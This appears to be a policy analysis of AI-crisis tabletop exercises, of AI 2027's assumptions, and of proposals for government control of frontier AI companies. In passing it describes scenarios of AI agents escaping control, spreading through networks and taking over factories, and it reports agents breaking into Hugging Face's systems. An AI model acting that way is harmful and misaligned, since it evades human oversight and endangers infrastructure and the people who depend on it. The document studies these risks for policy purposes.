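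The players also disagreed about which danger was worse, so two who believed the same intelligence report could give the president opposite advice. Those who worried mainly about falling behind China wanted to slow the Chinese programme or speed up the American one, while those who worried mainly about the safety of the technology were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

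People disagreed about timing largely because they meant different things by AGI. If it means software that can do most office work, the economy might take years to absorb it, giving a government time to hold hearings. But even a few weeks' delay might matter if AGI means a system that can quickly make itself far more capable. The company's announcement in the scenario does not resolve which meaning applies, because it is based on the company's own threshold.

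The players said they most lacked a way to check technical claims. They had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company was right about its own model, and the company would get government support if they believed it. They wanted more people in government who understood frontier AI at home and abroad, and they wanted an arrangement for working with the companies to be in place before a crisis began.

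Officials can learn much more from an independent test than from a company's own claim to have AGI. Suppose they initially think there is a 10% chance that the company has it. Suppose also that a company with AGI would certainly announce it, and that one without it might do so half the time because government support is valuable. After the announcement, officials should raise their estimate only to about 18%, or 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5). If an independent test that is right nine times out of ten then confirms the claim, the estimate rises to 67%.

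CAISSI could attempt such a test, but only with the company's permission. In the scenario, officials could get that permission by making access a condition of public money, because a company that asks for support is in a weak position to refuse an inspection.

### Robot Insurgency, Viral Uplift and the European exercises

Robot Insurgency starts with a cyberattack on cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control, which are spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories.

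Before the players knew who was responsible, they had to consider several suspects, and the best response to one could ruin the response to another. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help within days to lock down networks. A government that had already sent its fleet towards Taiwan would find it hard to ask for that help.

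The players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. But they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or whether the government could shut down only those. Once they knew about the agents, they wanted to counterattack, and their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Some thought the government should ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would smash equipment the country needed to recover.

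Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, it causes a pandemic, and governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players debated whether AI had changed the biological threat fundamentally or only made existing threats worse, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better surveillance to detect outbreaks early, which has little to do with AI companies.

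The most recent of these reports, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France that RAND Europe developed with UK AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, between 15 and 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT to carry out large-scale cyberattacks, and the players' government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer.

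This gave the officials a problem that the American scenarios lacked. Acting against the company would mean admitting their own mistake and damaging a national asset. They also could not independently assess the model and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so whatever influence they had over FlowGPT's developer no longer helped much.

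| Exercise | Runs and players | What divided the players | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 runs | Whether to outpace China or reach an understanding with it | Quick, reliable checks on claims about AGI |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 runs, 50 players | Whom to blame, and what to ask of civilians | Faster attribution, selective shutdowns and a plan written beforehand |
| Viral Uplift | 10 runs, 119 players | Whether to restrict models or pursue dangerous groups | Early warning of outbreaks |
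| European exercises | 3 runs, 15–20 officials each | When cyberattacks become a national crisis | Agreed thresholds, independent testing and more information from developers |

The need for the government's own technical judgment comes up repeatedly in these exercises, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The same institute designed them all with a similar method, and people who are asked what they lack will always list something. Real events are better evidence. For example, Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents had broken into its systems until OpenAI identified them as its own.

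A September 2025 meeting at the US Capitol offers weaker support, since it wasn't an exercise. About 80 people from government, industry and research attended, including two members of Congress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that participants found the government short of capacity to respond to more autonomous AI, and adds that it had not yet developed robust contingency plans. The remedies it lists include a government-wide coordination hub and more wargames. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) also recommends more wargames and more AI experts in government, but it is another RAND publication.

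### Exercises run by other groups

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 games of Intelligence Rising that facilitators ran over four years. Players represent governments or technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Tencent, so the companies can make their own moves instead of only being described in a briefing. The facilitators observed that races between players were destabilising, that cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding disaster, and that corporate and national interests were hard to align.

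Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on many more games than any single RAND report does. But the game puts players in something like a race from the start, and it is partly meant to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI. Players can learn from it how a race goes wrong, but it provides little evidence that a race is likely. The observation about corporate and national interests is more informative, since the Pentagon and Anthropic later had the same trouble.

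In the spring of 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, spent a full day on a scenario exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* presents its findings as preliminary but recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, because these are becoming more plausible and could happen soon.

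CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise set in the summer of 2027, in which Democratic and Republican members of two House committees played the US government. The AI agent that gave the paper its title played the Chinese government, and was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Unlike a RAND script, such an agent can respond to what the players do. But it would still reflect past operations, and a government with a new kind of weapon might behave differently.

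### The assumptions of *AI 2027*

The most widely read account of a government under this kind of pressure is *AI 2027*, a story the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain as its models take over AI research and improve themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four others, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

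The AI Futures Project offers on its *About Us* page to run the exercise for other groups. It doesn't seem to have published the results of individual games, so readers can't tell which of the government's decisions in the story come from players and which from the writers.

The government does little in the story before 2027. OpenBrain assures officials that its model will refuse malicious requests, and in late 2026 the Pentagon quietly begins to expand its contracts with the company. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows the White House a powerful unreleased model. After Chinese spies steal it, military and intelligence staff join the company's security team. In October 2027 a leak causes a public outcry, and the government sets up a committee with the company's leaders to oversee OpenBrain. For this to happen, the White House has to learn of developments early, understand them, work closely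 with one company and act within weeks.

It is too soon to judge the scenario's predictions for 2027. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Kokotajlo and his co-authors graded their own predictions for 2025 and found that progress on quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the briefing set in February 2027, 22 months after publication, would take place in early 2028 (22 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 34 months). The figure covers only one year of technical and other measurable progress, so it does not test the assumptions about the White House. Those can only be compared with how the government actually behaved in 2025 and 2026.

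The early government briefing in the story has partly come true, with Anthropic's early talks about Mythos Preview and the June 2026 order. But the story's briefing is about a model that OpenBrain is using for its own research, which the June order probably wouldn't cover.

In *AI 2027*, the president's advisers come to agree that AGI is probably near, but not on what to do about it. Real officials haven't agreed even that it is near, although Vance had read the scenario. Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* says that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry when one of the scenario's writers pushed his forecast to a later date. Marcus had called the scenario a work of fiction from the start. The writers pointed out in November 2025 that 2027 had only been the most likely year in their forecasts and that their median dates were later. An official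 who remembered only the date in the title could easily feel misled.

AI 2027's assumption that the government would favour one company looks the weakest. In summer 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four developers, and in 2026 it excluded one of them. Six companies signed the Accord. AI 2027 gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its competitors, and a government has good reason to attach itself to a company that far ahead. But GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos at hacking within weeks. When a government can get nearly the same product from another company, it doesn't need to favour one and can risk a dispute with a supplier.

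Officials acted faster when an order or request was aimed at one company. They took a week or less to designate Anthropic after an ultimatum, to restrict Fable 5 after its release and to get OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Actions that needed several agencies to agree took longer. Eight weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the June order, and about eleven between OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face and the creation of the Super Intelligence Force.

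So the government intervened earlier than in the story, where it is still placing orders at the end of 2026. The oversight committee of October 2027 would be a harder test, because officials would have to create a new institution with a company's leaders within weeks.

In the scenario AI 2027, China's government starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and merges the best researchers into one group. In reality, China's developers were still separate, competing companies.

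### Whether exercises exaggerate attention

Players in RAND's exercises think only about AI for two hours, which real cabinet members rarely do. In the spring of 2026, the US administration was fighting a war with Iran when it had to respond to Mythos. Trump was ready to sign the May draft of the AI order until a phone call that morning, which suggests that he hadn't thought about it for long.

The exercises also begin after the news has reached the cabinet. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal took nine days to get from a public inbox to the Australian prime minister's office. An exercise modelled on RAND's would have started on the ninth day and left out the delay.

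Competing demands on officials' attention matter less in some crises than in others. A cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles would get the president's attention whatever else was going on, but a confusing rise in hacking might not. Even the European officials, who had no other work that day, spent time debating whether they were facing a crisis. That is good evidence that the thresholds they asked for are needed, since people with less time would presumably find the question harder.

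The exercises may also make officials look worse than they are. Real cabinet members have secret intelligence and thousands of staff. The Robot Insurgency players didn't know which infrastructure to protect first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. A real secretary could have asked CISA for something better. Some capabilities that players said the country lacked may exist in government offices they couldn't contact during the exercise.

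The reply is fair, but it only addresses how good the answer is once somebody has asked the question. Staff can't help a minister who hasn't noticed the problem or doesn't consult them, and they may not have the answer themselves. The players in Smith and colleagues' exercises included former deputy secretaries, who knew what their departments could do, yet many players still thought existing capabilities would be insufficient.

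*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, a RAND paper by Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), drew partly on five tabletop exercises and concluded that governments alone were unlikely to manage the risks in time. It examined what businesses and civil society groups could do where the government doesn't act.

Better exercises could test both arguments. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players a quick way to identify the attacker, to see how much it helps. The result would show whether missing staff and intelligence explain the players' difficulties. Testing attention would take a different design. The facilitator could simulate a war and a banking panic during the same two hours and put the first sign of the AI crisis on page six of the briefing.

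## Proposals for direct government control of AI companies

In 2026 American companies still chose which models to train and, apart from a few weeks of government pressure in the summer, when to release them. Proposals to give the state control over those choices range from letting a regulator veto them to nationalizing the companies.

| Form of control | What would change | Legal power needed in the United States |
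|---|---|---|
| Stronger oversight | A regulator tests models and may be able to block training or release | A new law |
| State staff and security rules inside companies | Officials watch the work, and vetted employees do it under government security rules | Contracts with companies that agree, a new law for the rest |
| Public–private partnership | Governments and companies train the largest models together | Contracts, and money from Congress |
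| Single state-led project | Nobody outside the project may train a frontier model | Probably a new law, though some think existing powers could be enough |
| Full nationalization | The state owns the companies | A new law, and compensation for shareholders |

### From a veto to ownership

The companies themselves now ask for more oversight. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the government's testing centre, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release. If it missed the legal deadline, even for lack of staff, the company could release the model anyway. CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year and might miss many deadlines, in which case the requirement would delay releases without ensuring that the models were evaluated.

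By 30 November OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted to go further, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan. Amodei suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, and that companies should pause for 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. If a company now takes six months to develop each model and starts on the next immediately, that pause would make each cycle a third to a half longer. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

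David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. His objection is stronger against audits of every small custom model than against a veto on the largest training runs, because a company that can pay for such a run can also pay an auditor.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how milder rules could develop into a government veto over large training runs. Companies would first notify the government of a large run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval, as they do for a rocket launch. Governments could refuse advanced chips to companies that didn't comply. To detect secret runs, an auditor could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared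 run. The auditor would not learn what the chip is computing.

A government could also place officials inside AI companies and impose rules on them. In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, used the term "soft nationalization" for a gradual increase in state control over companies that remain privately owned. They expected the US government to pursue its security aims this way instead of buying the companies. It might, for example, require security clearances for employees who handle model weights or put an official on a company's safety committee.

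Companies have a reason to accept some government control because they need help against spies. RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights, and Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company met the third, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Companies may be unable to reach the fifth, which is meant to stop the most capable states, without help from intelligence agencies.

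Trump answered "I might" when asked whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had reportedly discussed a 5% stake, which would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation it was seeking. A stake would not necessarily give the government control, since it paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 and got no board seat.

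A "golden share", which carries a veto over particular decisions, would give the state more power for less money. Kim reports in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that some people want governments to have one for cases where AI threatens public safety. In 2025, the Trump administration got a golden share in US Steel as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the steelmaker. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't seeking approval for a sale like that, so the government would have to offer them something else in return or pass a law.

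Belfield would prefer the largest models to be trained by a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies. It would start with a pilot project, grow if the pilot went well, and later take in the remaining frontier projects. He thinks it would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one company or one country. Members would get access to chips they might not be able to afford alone.

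Kim's precedent for public control is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal electricity producer. Congress rejected Henry Ford's 1921 bid for a government dam and factories on the Tennessee River, and the TVA later extended public control over power in the region. The comparison is limited because the federal government already owned what Ford wanted to buy, whereas private companies own most AI data centres.

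In 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a state-led "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. But the measures it detailed were milder and would leave the companies in private hands. The commission recommended long-term government contracts for AI and cloud companies and the highest priority for their supplies.

Ackerman argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that the state should own these companies, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that a country can't leave to oligarchs. Adam Thierer argues against government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saying that every major technological revolution eventually leads to calls for sweeping political control.

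The price is a more practical obstacle. The Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. OpenAI's target valuation of $1.4 trillion and the nearly $2 trillion valuation that newspapers reported for Anthropic before its share sale add up to about a hundred times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. The government would also take on the companies' bills. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and can't cancel about 80% of it, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. Whoever owns the company would have to pay that share, about $414 billion. Even after buying both companies, the government wouldn't own Google's or Meta's models.

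### What the Defense Production Act and emergency powers allow

The Defense Production Act, on which Biden based his 2023 reporting requirement, has three parts in force, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII covers voluntary agreements with industry, among other things. The original Act of 1950 also allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953.

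Some uses of government authority over AI companies would be fairly routine. The Pentagon could demand priority access to a cloud company's computers, much as the government prioritized vaccine contracts during the pandemic. Lawyers disagree about more ambitious uses.

In February 2026 Hegseth suggested he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits on military use. The argument for this was that Anthropic already sold Claude, and the Act exists to give defence orders priority. But the Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. A court would have had to decide whether a usage policy counts as a term of sale, and whether a Claude retrained to refuse less is a different product. No court ruled on these questions because Hegseth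 chose the supply-chain designation instead.

The Act might also allow the government to shut down competitors to its own AI project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that the president can control the distribution of materials and services. If he directed all large computing clusters to that project, nobody else could train a frontier model, and he wouldn't have to nationalize any companies. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the Act appears to permit this, but that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

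There are two good reasons for doubt. To control a material's general distribution, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption and hardship in the civilian market. Advanced chips could meet the first condition, but Congress wrote the second to limit civilian hardship, so it is an awkward basis for closing a civilian market. The Supreme Court also held in 2022 that an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. The government could reply that the Court hasn't applied this doctrine to national security, as Justice Brett Kavanaugh pointed out in 2025.

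*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) notes that some conservatives objected even to using the Act for reporting. The AI companies that commented on Biden's proposed reporting rule didn't object to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic wanted changes to the details.

Congress may narrow the Act. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This would constrain the president only weakly, because he declares national emergencies himself. The Act also needs regular renewal, so a project that relied on it for years would depend on Congress extending it each time. It lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and most of it was due to expire again on 30 September 2026. Trump invoked it for oil production on 22 October, according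 to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, so Congress had presumably extended it.

Other emergency powers are narrower. A 1977 law lets the president block transactions after declaring an emergency, but only where a foreign country or person has an interest. The president could use it to cut off a company's customers in China but not to merge two American companies. A 1948 law on conscription still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a military order. That power covers only goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme, so it would be hard to apply to a chatbot with millions of civilian users.

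A president has a weak legal case for seizing private companies unless Congress has authorized it. Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no authority to do so. Woodrow Wilson had taken over the railways in 1917 under a 1916 law. The government compensated the owners and returned the railways in 1920.

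A legally doubtful power can still be useful as a threat. In November 2026 Pentagon leaders discussed using the Defense Production Act to press Nvidia to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, according to three unnamed people cited by the Washington Post, as relayed in Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. The Act does not clearly let the government appoint a chief executive, but one source said officials could have made Nvidia shift production to military projects. A Pentagon official denied that the discussions took place. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned a law for wartime mobilisation into a general tool of economic intervention, and the Nvidia story, if true, would be an extreme case of this.

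### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known prediction of state control comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027, as officials came to see AI as the greatest national security challenge since the atomic bomb.

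Winter and Bullock summarise this as a ban on private work on the most powerful AI, combined with trillions of dollars for a government project. Aschenbrenner was less definite about the form, and thought the companies might work for the Pentagon as Lockheed Martin does, or join a national effort more or less voluntarily.

His prediction of when officials would become alarmed looks fairly accurate. Officials from the Treasury to the NSA took Mythos Preview seriously within weeks in the spring of 2026. But there was no sign of a government project by December, though the forecast still has two years to run. When the Accord was signed in September, Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

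### The argument that governments will take control

People who expect state control, whether through a central project or quieter means, usually rely on four premises:

1. AI will become decisive for national security.
2. Officials will recognise this in time.
3. The government has the means to take control.
4. The companies can't resist.

AI already matters for security, but calling it decisive is a much stronger claim. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview's hacking ability within weeks, and Chinese developers are months behind. If rivals catch up that quickly, a government gains little by seizing the leading company. Supporters of government control reply that a system able to improve itself could make a lead of a few months permanent. Nobody has shown that this will happen or ruled it out, and the rest of their argument depends heavily on it.

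Supporters of direct government control expect national security staff to recognise the danger before politicians do, because their job is to watch for changes in the balance of power. This was partly right in 2026, but the danger officials recognised was from hacking, and Trump kept calling broader warnings a hoax. The other difficulty is that governments move slowly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. It took eight weeks to produce a voluntary order about Mythos, and a national project would also need money from Congress, secure buildings and thousands of vetted staff.

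The government has better means of stopping companies than of replacing them. Frontier training needs huge, visible data centres and chips from a concentrated supply chain, so officials can find a data centre and cut off its chips. Belfield notes that many steps in that chain have one to three companies, whereas the controlled goods for nuclear technology have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. Running a frontier project is much harder. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion under the Defense Production Act for 2027, mostly for things like minerals and munitions, and Anthropic's reported computing commitments are 17 times that amount. Controlling domestic companies also does nothing about foreign developers or models that people have already downloaded.

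Companies have sometimes complied with the government and sometimes resisted. Anthropic switched off two models the day it received Lutnick's letter, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 without any order. This fits a version of the argument in which control starts informally, with a few officials who ask to follow a company's progress, mention the export laws, and ask for more as the models improve. But Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, won one of its two court cases and kept growing. Companies can also persuade officials not to give an order in the first place, as Sacks's phone call in May showed.

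An argument with four plausible premises can still be unlikely to hold. If each premise has a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 24% (0.7⁴). At 90% each, it is about 66%. Partial control requires weaker premises, since officials can put inspectors in a company without believing that AI will decide the next war. Partial control therefore seems likely, and some already existed in the summer of 2026. A single project before 2029 seems less likely than not.

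Supporters also say that people worried about AI have neglected direct government control by treating nationalization as the only option and dismissing it as clumsy. That complaint was fair when the debate was mostly about private companies and voluntary promises, but it is less fair now that Congress has licensing bills before it and chief executives ask for a government veto.

### Whether one project would be safer

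Centralization would give thieves fewer targets. Guards, classified networks and counter-intelligence officers could protect one project better than they could protect six companies. Centralization would also end the race between American companies, so the project could delay a dangerous model without losing customers to a rival.

Fewer projects would also mean fewer chances of a disastrous mistake. Suppose six companies each have a 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system. If the chances are independent, the risk that at least one does is about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). A single project run with the same care would have a 5% risk, and even at five times that risk it would be slightly safer than the six companies combined. But this calculation leaves out foreign projects, and a national effort might make China speed up. Supporters answer that two governments can negotiate more easily than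 a dozen companies, as Washington and Moscow did over the spread of nuclear weapons.

The democratic argument for government control is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. However, a president who controls the only frontier AI may become harder to remove, because he could use it to watch opponents or to replace officials who might refuse an illegal order. In 2026 a company could refuse to let the Pentagon use its model for mass surveillance, but a government project would have no outside supplier that could refuse.

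A government project might also lose some of the best researchers. Many came from abroad and would struggle to get security clearances, and others wouldn't want to do secret military work. Anthropic's facility clearance alone took 18 months.

Secrecy would remove some of the ways people found mistakes in 2026. Hugging Face published what had happened to it, OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, and Anthropic then searched its own records. In a classified project, each of those steps might have stayed secret or never happened. A single project would also have no second team to notice errors in its methods, and a spy would need to infiltrate only one place.

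The government could get most of the security benefit without centralization by requiring the same protection at several companies. Ending the domestic race is a better argument for a single project, but a law that slowed every American developer could achieve much of the same effect while leaving some rivals to check one another.

### Safeguards for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, and proposes seven safeguards in case it does:

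- urgent reporting of dangerous capabilities, with a protected channel for staff who disagree
- risk thresholds at which work stops, and emergency pauses that both technical staff and leaders can start
- a board of technical experts that can refuse permission to train a new model
- internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe
- a division that follows rival countries and prepares for diplomatic crises
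- research into ways of verifying an international agreement
- limits on how much of its research the project hands over to AI

The US government would probably accept urgent reporting, since it has done something similar before. Hastings-Woodhouse models this reporting on CRITIC, a system from 1959 for sending urgent intelligence to top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. The division for rival countries would also suit an intelligence agency.

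The board would be much harder to establish, because a president would have to let experts halt a project that he might think decisive in the contest with China. Congress could give the board that authority by law, but since 2020 the Supreme Court has limited Congress's power to protect members of such boards from dismissal. The White House asked CAISI's new director to resign within days of his starting in April 2026, which suggests how it might treat a board that tried to halt a project.

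Pauses would conflict with the project's purpose. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's leaders to be ready to abandon the race if they can't make the technology safe, while the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project wanted one "dedicated to racing". Congress would have the most influence at the start, when the project needed its first funding. It could refuse to fund each larger training run until the board had approved that run.

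### Building capacity first

Winter and Bullock think governments should put off the decision about control and prepare for it. They see a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what future AI systems will be able to do, so detailed rules written now could easily be wrong, but building a competent regulator takes years. They therefore want to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on information, staff and legal authority that governments can use later.

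Their measures include reports to the government, audits, whistleblower protections and official tests of models. They estimate that Biden's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. They also want agencies, rather than legislators, to define which models a law covers. A 2024 California bill would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind R1.

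Giving the government its own experts and secure computers would be useful whether or not the future Aschenbrenner predicts arrives. It would help the government run a central project if one became necessary, and give it more alternatives to one. But it would also make a takeover easier, because the government could then run a project that it can't run today, and waiting is risky if the decisive systems arrive quickly. Winter and Bullock reject licensing for now, whereas Amodei wants the government to have the power to block training before it needs to use it.

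Winter and Bullock's most practical argument is that their plan is more politically realistic than strict regulation. Events since they published it in April 2026 cast doubt even on that. The government's testing centre has lost two directors and stopped publishing its results. Raising its budget to its British counterpart's level would cost about $70 million a year, roughly 0.2% of the Pentagon's request under the Defense Production Act for 2027.
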